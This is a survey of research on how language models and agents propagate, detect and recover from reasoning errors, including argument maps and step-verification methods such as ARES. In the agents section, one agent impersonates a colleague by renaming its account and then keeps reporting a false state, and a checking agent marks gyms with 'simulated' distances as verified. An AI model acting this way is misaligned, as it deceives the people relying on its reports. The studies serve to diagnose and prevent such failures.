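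To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were just as vulnerable. These were new errors, since a model can still add the next number correctly to a wrong total. Sinha and colleagues call the effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

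The thinking versions of Qwen3 didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have avoided the effect because they weren't building on intermediate conclusions. Working without intermediate conclusions is practical for a sum when all the numbers are still in view, but in a long proof, working everything out again at each line would be far too slow. Deleting older turns also helped the non-thinking models, but this too suits a task in which only the latest total matters.

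Thinking also let models do much longer sums in one turn. GPT-5 could correctly add 2,176 numbers at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,750 additions. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

### Seven kinds of interference

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied repair directly by disrupting the reasoning of nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems that all the models had solved. They cut each model's own chain of thought at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length, applied each of seven interventions at each point, and had the same model continue eight times from each result, for a total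 of 168,000 continuations per model. The last column of the table gives the median change in chain length across the nine models.

| Interference | What the researchers did | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's step | Added a step meant to be correct, written by a model without reasoning training | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the whole chain so far | −37% |
| Random characters | Made the last step unreadable | +18% |
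| Encyclopedia text | Replaced the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Wrong step | Added a plausible but faulty step | +16% |
| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated thought | Replaced the last step with the start of reasoning about another topic | +35% |

Most models recovered from most kinds of interference, with at least five of the eight continuations reaching the right answer on nearly every problem. Early interference did more damage than late interference, and the smallest model recovered worst. The pattern was similar on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

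The strongest models could also cope with repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. When QwQ-32B took over the smallest model's disrupted chains, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. When the smallest model took over QwQ-32B's disrupted chains, it recovered on only 67.1%. The ability of the model making the repair therefore mattered far more than the quality of the text it inherited.

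### The role of expressed doubt

Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to count the sentences after each disruption that expressed doubt about earlier reasoning. Such sentences normally made up 15.3% of the total. Their share jumped after most kinds of disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. One planted false claim was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The tested model generated "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem statement.

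Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same assertive style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. It also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it was meant to preserve the content.

The researchers conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover. But paraphrasing also changes many other things. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased mathematics chains with the originals and judged 7% of them not equivalent, so some of the lost accuracy may come from altered content.

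A more direct test was to add the word "Wait" after the interference. When reasoning on logic problems was disrupted 10% of the way through, this raised the share of problems where most continuations were right by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated thought, 3.0 points after a paraphrase and 0.9 points after a wrong step. Most models had little room to improve after a wrong step.

### What the recovery cost and how hard it was

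Irrelevant encyclopedia text more than tripled the average length of the chains wherever the researchers inserted it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus inflates the averages, since it wrote about five times as much even when the inserted text was an ordinary step from another model. It seems to have been reacting to the interruption itself. The median increase after a planted wrong step was only 16%.

The recovery rates probably overstate how well these models repair their own mistakes. Each model was tested only on problems it had already solved, and Jia and Mu found that errors spread further on harder problems. A model could also recover by solving the problem again from the beginning, without noticing which step was wrong.

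Some of the planted errors may have been correct steps. The paper's example problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. In the printed "wrong" step, the new number is 500 plus the original, which equals nine times the original minus 12. This restates the problem exactly and leads to the right answer, 64.

### Foreign thoughts at the start of the reasoning

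Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. They used four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a faulty solution to the right question.

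When asked whether a passage was helpful, the larger models almost always recognised rambling and unrelated reasoning but were much worse at recognising faulty solutions. The researchers then placed the same passages at the start of each model's own thinking and let it continue. Accuracy fell for every kind of passage, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. The models usually followed even the unrelated passages they had recognised as unhelpful when the text appeared to be their own.

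Larger models were sometimes worse. After the first tenth of an unrelated chain, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures, and in 28 it continued with the unrelated topic. In 29 of the 30 it stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check details within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after faulty solutions and full-length altered questions, but accuracy in those cases still reached at most about half its normal level.

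The tasks in the two experiments differed. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step in a chain that the model had written itself, so the model could still build on the sound work before that step. Yang and colleagues put the inserted text before any of the model's own reasoning, and in the longest versions it was an entire chain of thought with a final answer, so the model had to discard all the reasoning so far and return to the question. They also took their faulty solutions from questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong at least once, whereas von Recum and colleagues, in their later study, used only problems that all their models could solve.

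The two studies' designs are most similar in their use of unrelated text, and their results agree there. In von Recum and colleagues' study, an unrelated thought was one of the more disruptive kinds of interference for some models, and the kind for which "Wait" helped most. Unrelated passages were also among the most damaging in Yang and colleagues' study.

Neither study tested the leading closed models. Yang and colleagues couldn't include OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because outsiders had no access to either model's thinking.

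### Mistakes that nobody planted

Phan and colleagues found that models recovered silently from their own mistakes far less often than from planted ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from harder problems by cutting chains of thought three quarters of the way through and having the same model write the rest again. The study tested five open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, using only problems that a model got right some of the time.

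The new ending reached the original answer again 45 to 96% of the time when that answer was right and 14 to 62% of the time when it was wrong, depending on the model and the problems. Many wrong answers were therefore not yet settled after three quarters of the reasoning, although the new answer could also be wrong. The 62% figure came from gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of the five models, on AIME 2025.

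The difference between the two rates can also serve as a warning sign. Whether an answer stayed the same when the ending was rewritten separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80. This signal beat five others, including the model's stated confidence, in 15 of 20 comparisons.

### Agents that build on their own notes and tables

An agent's mistakes can last longer because it saves notes, files and tables and later uses them as premises. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. One of their seven types of failure is *history error accumulation*. In their database example, an agent makes a table early on without excluding deleted records. All its later analyses use that table, so its totals are too high. Each later query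 may be valid, so someone who checked only the last one would not find the error.

As Wang, Bai and colleagues combined more subtasks, success generally held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. A constant error rate *e* per step would instead give a success rate of (1 − *e*)ⁿ over *n* steps, which falls fastest at the beginning. They attribute many of the failures to bad plans and forgotten instructions, which a constant error rate doesn't capture. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the exact points where success dropped are out of date.

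*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report depended on the false belief that the agent had asked Turner.

They then had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. The typical mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs, the agents kept and reused the mistaken information. In 68, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 60 of those the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent responsible for checking noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still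 reported those gyms as verified.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken information. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again. This resembles the fake corrections that Jiang and colleagues describe.

We can't tell from these figures how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample contained only failed runs. Runs in which an agent dropped a false belief were more likely to succeed and so be left out. Humans also didn't systematically check Claude's labels, though in 52 of 88 runs the starting point Claude marked was within one step of the decisive mistake that human annotators had previously marked. In 11 runs Claude marked a later step than the annotators had, and the researchers checked those by hand.

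Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

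## Maps of which claims support which

If an agent discovers that it never asked Alex Turner anything, it has to find every later note that assumed it had. This is much easier with an *argument map*, a graph whose nodes are claims and whose links show which claims support or attack others. Doyle's program built such a map as it ran by storing every belief with its justifications. A chain of thought is ordinary text, so someone has to build the map afterwards by splitting the text into claims, labelling each claim's role, and linking it to its premises.

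Suppose a model has to work out the day of the week on 1 March 2028, given that 1 February 2028 is a Tuesday. It writes six sentences.

| Line | Sentence | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose February has 28 days. | Assumption | None |
| 2 | Then 1 March is exactly four weeks after 1 February, so it is a Tuesday too. | Inference | Rests on line 1 and the question |
| 3 | But 2028 is divisible by 4, so it is a leap year. | Check | Rests on the question; attacks line 1 |
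| 4 | February has 29 days in a leap year. | Fact | None |
| 5 | So 1 March is four weeks and one day after 1 February. | Inference | Rests on lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 1 March 2028 is a Wednesday. | Conclusion | Rests on line 5 and the question |

The links back from line 6 lead to lines 5, 4 and 3 and to the question, but not to lines 1 and 2. Those two lines are an abandoned branch, so the false claim in line 2 doesn't count against the answer. The links forward from line 4 show that if line 4 were wrong, lines 5 and 6 would need rechecking.

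### Finding the premises of each step

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Removing any member of the set must make the step impossible to verify.

Two methods use a language model to find these premises. In the *aggregative* method, the model reads the solution so far and lists all the premises of the newest step at once. In the *dyadic* method, it considers each earlier step separately, which takes 780 queries for a 40-step solution instead of about 40. The extra queries didn't improve the results overall. On correct solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found 99.0% of the true premises with the dyadic method, compared with 93.7% with the aggregative method, but the share of its proposed premises that were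 right fell from 89.4% to 75.3%. Models often wrongly linked a step to the premises of its premises.

The table gives results for the aggregative method on all solutions. *Precision* is the share of proposed links that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true links that the model finds.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% |
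| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 81.3% | 97.6% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 65.6% | 89.3% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 67.4% | 63.5% | 55.9% | 59.7% |

The "true" links came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its premise annotations and found problems in four.

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one does no harm. But extra links do matter when a claim is withdrawn, because each wrong link from it would cast doubt on a step that never depended on it. On MATH, about three in ten of the links proposed by the two best models in the table were wrong.

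### Judging a step on its premises alone

Mukherjee and colleagues then used the maps to look for errors. In the ordinary method, a model reads the question and the whole solution so far, then labels the newest step as correct, a fresh error or a propagated error. In their method, the model checks the step's arithmetic in isolation, then whether the step follows from its premises, with the rest of the solution hidden. A program then follows the links and labels a step a propagated error if it passes both checks but depends on a faulty premise.

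If line 4 of the example had listed February as having 30 days, the conclusion in lines 5 and 6 that 1 March was a Thursday could still have followed validly. The model would only need to catch the mistake in line 4, and the program would then label lines 5 and 6.

GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. The next table shows how often each method correctly labelled each kind of step in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

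| Kind of step | Llama 70B, whole solution | Llama 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Fresh error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Propagated error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

By far the largest gain is on propagated errors, which the model no longer has to identify itself. The new method hides irrelevant text, asks two narrower questions and hands part of the job to a program, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. A test in which a model judged each step with the whole solution in view, followed by the same program, would show how much hiding the text contributes.

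The method also raises more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. False alarms can spread, because the program treats sound steps as propagated errors if they rest on a step the model wrongly rejected.

Planted errors were again easier to detect than natural ones. Using only the premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions with natural errors.

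### Mapping long reasoning traces

The solutions in that study were short. Reasoning models also write plans, second thoughts and abandoned attempts, which a map of only premises and conclusions cannot represent. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scheme for such text with eight types of node and 14 types of link. A node can be shorter than a sentence, so "x should be 17, but I should double-check" is split into an inference and a plan. The links include "infer", "verify", "backtrack", "support" and "attack".

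Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two working independently on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for links, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Other annotators might agree less, because these four had helped develop the scheme and received the text already divided into nodes.

Language models then mapped 1,260 traces from five models on competition mathematics, science questions and debates. The best model's links had an F1 score of 0.65 against the human maps. (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.) When the researchers corrected 30 of the machine-drawn maps, the originals scored 0.87 against the corrected versions. This score may be too high because someone correcting a finished map may leave a doubtful link in place.

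In the traces from reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors had no path to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one.

The 79.6% may be too high, though, because a missing link can make a harmful error look harmless. If a mapper has an independent 87% chance of finding each link, it will find all five links in a path only about half the time.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) could check claims more reliably because they used grid puzzles that run as software. A program could test a claim such as "this cell is a 9" against the rules and the solution. A language model then looked for a puzzle rule that would derive each claim from earlier ones. If the trace lacked a premise the rule needed, the model added a placeholder for it.

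The links between claims were less reliable than the claims themselves. The researchers inspected 200 derivations by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error. At that rate, if errors were independent, all the derivations in a four-step argument would be correct only about a third of the time.

### Tentative claims and second reasons

In ReasoningFlow, an assumption has a *scope*, which covers everything that depends on it. "It is a Tuesday too" in line 2 of the example falls within the scope of "suppose February has 28 days", so the map doesn't count it as an answer the model asserted. The scheme also links remarks such as "I'm not sure" to the claims they are about. On mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those they were uncertain about and 45.6% of those they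 doubted or rejected. Written doubt is therefore some evidence that a step is wrong, but the map doesn't record how strong the doubt was or pass it on to later claims.

Berdoz and colleagues label tentative claims but don't look for their derivations. Their maps can therefore show that a model was guessing but not what it based the guess on, which someone would need to know to judge the guess.

Claims with more than one independent reason cause a different problem. Suppose either the sparks or the arc damage would be enough to verify that the cable started the workshop fire. Under Mukherjee and colleagues' definition, each is a complete set of premises by itself, and the definition doesn't determine which one belongs in the map. Berdoz and colleagues look for only one derivation of each claim. If a map contained only one of the two reasons and that reason were withdrawn, the map would wrongly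 show the claim as unsupported. The program in *Grounded Continuation* can make the same mistake. ReasoningFlow handles this better, because its "support" link connects two nodes that reach the same claim independently.

### Argument graphs with strengths

None of these maps grades how strongly a premise supports a claim. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does, though it generates new arguments rather than mapping an existing chain of thought. A language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. The model gives each argument a *base strength* between 0 and 1, and a formula called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) uses all the arguments to calculate how strong the claim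 is.

The formula first combines the strengths of all the supporters, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, into a single number:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number *A* in the same way. With no supporters, *S* is 0, and with no attackers, *A* is 0. If the claim has base strength *b*, its final strength is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × (*S* − *A*) if *S* is greater than *A*

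*b* − *b* × (*A* − *S*) otherwise

If a claim has a base strength of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.4, then *S* − *A* is 0.4. The claim therefore moves 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Suppose the supporter now faces an objection with a strength of 0.5. The supporter's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This equals the attacker's strength, so the claim returns to 0.5. Doubt about a premise therefore automatically weakens the claim that rests on it.

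Freedman and colleagues prove that, under this formula, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim. A user who disagrees with a verdict can therefore change an argument's strength and know which way the result can move. In one of their examples, the method wrongly rejected a claim because of an opposing argument with a strength of 0.9. That argument was fallacious, and lowering its strength to 0.5 reversed the verdict.

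The tests covered three sets of 500 true or false claims, drawn from common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. The method classified a claim as true if its final strength was above 0.5. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o mini with one supporter and one attacker per claim.

| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 77% | 74% |
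| Chain of thought | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Argument graph, model rates the claim first | 81% | 74% | 71% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |

When the model also rated the claim itself, the graph was about as accurate as ordinary prompting. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5 and only the arguments counted, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower. The larger GPT-4o showed the same gap on the medical claims, scoring 83% with its own rating and 74% without it. Much of the method's accuracy therefore comes from the model's initial opinion of the claim, and the graph doesn't include the reasons for that opinion. The models are old, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could improve the arguments.

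### Why a strength is not a probability

Freedman and colleagues call the result a "degree of acceptability", but their illustration shows it as a percentage of confidence, and it doesn't behave like a probability. Suppose a supporter has a strength of 0.6. If the claim it supports starts at 0.5, the formula raises it to 0.8, just as evidence that multiplied its odds by four would. If the claim starts at 0.01, the formula raises it to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.60, whereas the same evidence would raise its probability to only about 4%. Anyone who read 0.60 as a probability would consider a very unlikely claim more likely than not on the basis of one moderately good argument.

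DF-QuAD also treats supporters as independent. Two supporters at 0.8 combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, but if the second only restates the first, their combined strength should still be 0.8. In the first example, adding such a duplicate would raise the claim from 0.7 to 0.78 without any new evidence.

In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a partial remedy for double counting. They had several small language models write arguments about the same claim, then either kept all the arguments or merged those with similar meanings. Merging lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Double counting could still cause overconfidence that this test can't detect, because accuracy depended only on whether the final strength reached 0.5. If double counting raised a true claim's strength from 0.7 to 0.78, the verdict would be the same.

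Merging arguments by meaning also fails to address shared sources, which are the real cause of double counting. Two very different arguments can come from the same study, while two independent witnesses may give nearly identical reports. To avoid double counting, a map needs to record where each argument came from.

### Links that the reasoning never used

A language model that looks for premises may find good ones that the original reasoning never used. In the example about Einstein's death, it would link 1955 to the birth year and the age of 66 because the text presents them as the basis for that date, but the model that wrote the chain may simply have remembered the date.

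Lee and colleagues compared their links with a causal measure that Bogdan and colleagues proposed in 2025. This measure blocks the model's attention to one step and records how much the token probabilities in a later step change. For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, it predicted the links in the map no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps.

The mismatch fits Du and colleagues' finding that the text is a poor guide to which steps influenced the model, but it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. Distance seems to affect the causal measure strongly, and if the trace states a premise twice, the model can still use the second copy when the first is blocked.

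### What maps do for human readers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, tested whether seeing a model's arguments as a map helps people judge them. They assigned 204 participants to verbal logic problems or visual pattern puzzles, and showed them the arguments either as a map or as organised text with the same content. Participants answered each question, read the argument and could then change their answer. The argument supported a wrong answer in five of the 15 questions.

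On the verbal problems, people with maps followed wrong arguments 14 percentage points less often and switched to or kept the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard questions. On the visual puzzles, people with maps resisted wrong arguments and got the right answer 23 points less often, and they rejected more of the correct arguments. Wang and colleagues suggest that an abstract graph doesn't help people check details in a picture.

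People found the maps less satisfying and less usable on the verbal problems, where the maps helped, and more engaging and helpful on the visual puzzles, where the maps did harm.

GPT-5.4 wrote the arguments to justify answers that the researchers had chosen, so the study doesn't show whether maps help people read a real chain of thought. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) studied that use more directly in *When the Chain Breaks*. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who complained of repetition in long traces and of losing track of which premises led to which conclusions when a model corrected itself. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which finds premises with Mukherjee and colleagues' method and draws arcs to show how errors spread.

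ReasonDiag checks facts by searching the web and checks logic with a theorem-proving program. When a search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence about a claim, the system flags the claim as a factual error for the user to review. This catches more mistakes but risks treating an unsupported claim as false. Chen and colleagues conclude from interviews with 16 participants that the system helps people find errors and their causes. Interviews are weak evidence of that, given how far opinion and performance diverged in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

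Analysts can also use maps to test their own arguments. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts claims and evidence from documents and lets an analyst set a piece of evidence aside to see whether a claim still stands. The system flags any earlier summary that a change has made out of date. A language model makes suggestions, but only the analyst can add them to the working argument.

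In one scenario, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of supporting evidence and four opposing ones. The support looks weaker once the researcher colours the evidence by source, because 12 of the 16 supporting pieces come from just four studies in mice. A trial in patients found no added benefit. The case for the drug assumes that results in mice carry over to people, which is not stated in any of the documents. The system adds this assumption to the map and marks it as inferred, so the researcher can question it and limit the claim to mice.

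Vink and colleagues wrote this scenario to illustrate the system, so it doesn't show how often analysts would notice such a gap. They also interviewed four experts, who distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from how much it should count. The experts said how much it should count depends on things such as authority, credibility and how recent the evidence is, which a link between two claims doesn't capture.

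## Checking each step against the premises that survived

A map shows which claims a step rests on, but someone still has to judge whether the step is sound. The easiest way is to give a language model the whole chain and ask it to judge every step. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models used this way miss most propagated errors.

ClaimTrees, a set of puzzles built by You and colleagues, makes this failure easy to see. Each puzzle has a starting symbol and a list of rules such as "from H3, derive AZ", and the chain applies one rule per step. The chain uses one rule that is missing from the list, so every step from that point on is unsound. In the example below, no rule leads from AZ to SG. A score of 1 means the method fully accepts the step.

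| Step | Judge reads the whole chain | Judge treats all earlier steps as premises | ARES | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive H3 from VD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | Sound |
| Derive SG from AZ (no such rule) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Unsound |
| Derive C6 from SG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Unsound |

The last step uses a real rule, and its premise, SG, is on the line above. A judge that sees both lines will accept the step unless it ignores the line it has just rejected, and language models are poor at ignoring text in their context. Judging the steps one at a time doesn't solve this if the rejected line stays among the premises.

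### How ARES scores a step

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), the method that You and colleagues propose, hides rejected claims from the judge. The judge is a language model that receives a list of premises and one claim, and rates how likely it is that the premises entail the claim. Its seven possible answers run from "very likely", which counts as 1, to "very unlikely", which counts as 0. The method then works as follows:

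1. Keep each statement given in the problem with a set probability, 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Ask the judge how probable it is that the kept statements entail the first claim in the chain.
3. Keep that claim as a premise with the probability the judge gave, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Do the same for each later claim, showing the judge only what has survived so far.
5. Repeat the whole run many times and average the judge's ratings of each claim.

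Suppose the investigator of the workshop fire is 90% sure that an invoice belongs to this workshop. The next claim is that the cable came from the supplier on the invoice. The judge rates it at 0.9 when the invoice is among the premises and at 0.1 when it isn't. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 keep the invoice, and 810 of those go on to keep the claim about the supplier. So do 10 of the other 100 runs. The claim's score is

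0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The claim after that is that the supplier needs a warning. The judge rates it at 0.95 if the claim about the supplier has survived and at 0.05 if it hasn't, so its score is

0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.788

The doubt about the invoice has reached the warning, although no rating along the way mentioned it.

ARES also handles shared sources correctly, because each premise stays in or out for a whole run. If two steps rest only on the same invoice, they survive or fail together, so ARES counts the doubt about that invoice once.

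ARES also handles claims that have a second reason. If either the sparks or the arc damage alone would be enough to blame the cable, the claim that the cable is to blame survives in every run that keeps at least one of them. Many argument maps represent this case incorrectly, but ARES does not need a map because the judge is given every surviving claim.

### Leaving out a premise is not supposing it false

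The arithmetic is the same as for a single link between a premise and a conclusion, but the second number means something different. For a single link, *b* was the probability of the conclusion if the premise is false. ARES instead withholds the premise from the judge, without stating that it is false.

Suppose the premise is that the laboratory found arc damage in the cable. Without the laboratory's report, the remaining evidence might still make the cable 40% likely to be the cause. If the laboratory had looked and found no damage, that might fall to 10%. ARES would use the 40%, because it leaves the premise out rather than treating it as false. Its scores are therefore closer to grades of support, not probabilities that claims are true, and leaving out a premise is a form of support withdrawal.

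In strict deduction the difference usually disappears, because a conclusion that needs a premise doesn't follow if that premise is absent or false. In everyday reasoning the difference can be large, and anyone who reads an ARES score as the chance of being right will then be misled. A true conclusion can also deserve a low score. For example, the claim that Einstein died in 1955 should score close to zero if the premises are that he was born in 1879 and died at 66, provided the judge relies on those premises and not on its own knowledge.

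The rating scale counts "neutral" as 0.5, so if the judge gives that rating to a claim unrelated to the premises, ARES will keep the claim in half the runs and let later steps use it as a premise.

### How many runs it takes

The average from a limited number of runs will differ a little from the average over endlessly many. You and colleagues prove that, for a chain of *m* claims, every score is within ε of that ideal average with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

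*N* = ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% assurance, this is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 runs. You et al. use 90% assurance, which takes 265. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so a thousand steps at 95% assurance would take about 530. Halving the permitted error to 0.05 has a larger effect and would raise the 300 runs for ten steps to about 1,200.

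In practice, ARES needs fewer judgments than the formula implies, because the same question to the judge recurs in many runs and the program can reuse the answer. Across the paper's tests, it needed between 3% and 31% of the implied number.

You et al. describe this as a certified guarantee of soundness, but it covers only sampling error. If the judge accepts a bad step every time, more runs will only increase confidence in the wrong score.

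### Where dropping bad premises helps

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over sound and unsound steps, for ARES and for a judge that reads the whole chain. Both methods used the same two language models as judges.

| Test | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Whole chain, GPT-4o-mini | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Whole chain, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 90.3% | 62.8% | 72.3% | 50.2% |
| Recipes with a missing ingredient | 63.3% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 36.6% |
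| DeltaBench (long chains of thought) | 70.8% | 38.1% | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| PRMBench (altered mathematics solutions) | 64.0% | 64.3% | 63.6% | 67.5% |

On ClaimTrees, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored at least 89% even on chains of 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On PRMBench, the plain judge matched ARES with one model and beat it with the other. You et al. explain that propagated errors are less common in natural reasoning, and that these datasets' annotators didn't always mark them.

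Dropping premises contributed little to ARES's apparent win on DeltaBench. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.9% when it judged each step against everything before it, including the bad lines, so most of the gain over the whole-chain judge came from judging steps one at a time. The evidence for dropping premises comes from the puzzles and the recipes, which You and colleagues designed so that errors would propagate.

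In a further test, each method had to choose between a correct PRMBench solution and an altered one. When the choice depended only on the final step's score, ARES picked the correct solution 66% of the time. Judging each step against all earlier steps did so only 24% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because the final steps often tied at a perfect score. When the choice depended on the average score of all the steps, judging against all earlier steps did slightly better than ARES (79% versus 73%). An early error lowers the average directly, but it affects the final step's score only if the method takes uncertainty about earlier steps into account when scoring later ones.

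### Stopping at the first error

A simpler approach is to check the steps in order and stop when one fails, so that each step is checked only against premises that have already passed. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how much text to check at a time and how much earlier material to show the judge.

The first test used triangles of four-digit numbers, in which each number below the top row is the sum of the two neighbours above it, down to a single number. A triangle that starts from eight numbers takes 28 additions, and half of the triangles contained one wrong digit. The score combines the share of correct solutions that the judge passed with the share of faulty ones in which it found the first error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5% when it checked a whole triangle at once and 98.1% when it checked one addition at a time. The prompt for the whole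 triangle told the model to examine every addition, and its written reasoning seemed to do so. A judge can therefore appear to follow such an instruction without checking each step.

Ordinary solutions don't divide so neatly, so for those Fang and colleagues had the judge check one paragraph at a time, given all the approved paragraphs. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's scores, along with those for Mukherjee and colleagues' method, which provides only the premises a model has selected.

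| Problems | Whole solution | Selected premises only | All approved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 74.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH | 60.7% | 66.5% | 75.2% |
| Olympiad problems | 48.9% | not tested | 62.2% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that picking out premises is too error-prone for loosely written text, and that extra context does less harm than a missing premise. They took the rival method's figures from its developers' published replies to reviewers, so the comparison is not controlled.

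Checking in pieces also caused more false alarms with some judges. On the olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 found the first error in 57.0% of faulty solutions, up from 30.9%, but it passed 64.6% of correct ones, down from 90.0%.

A checker that stops at the first error doesn't evaluate any later steps, even those that don't depend on the error. It also treats the first step that fails as the one at fault. Suppose the investigator writes, "The workshop closed at six, so nobody was inside at nine," and the next line quotes a witness who was inside at nine. The first line is plausible given what came before, so a checker that goes through the steps in order will accept it and then reject the witness's statement. ARES can make the same mistake, because most of its runs would keep the first line.

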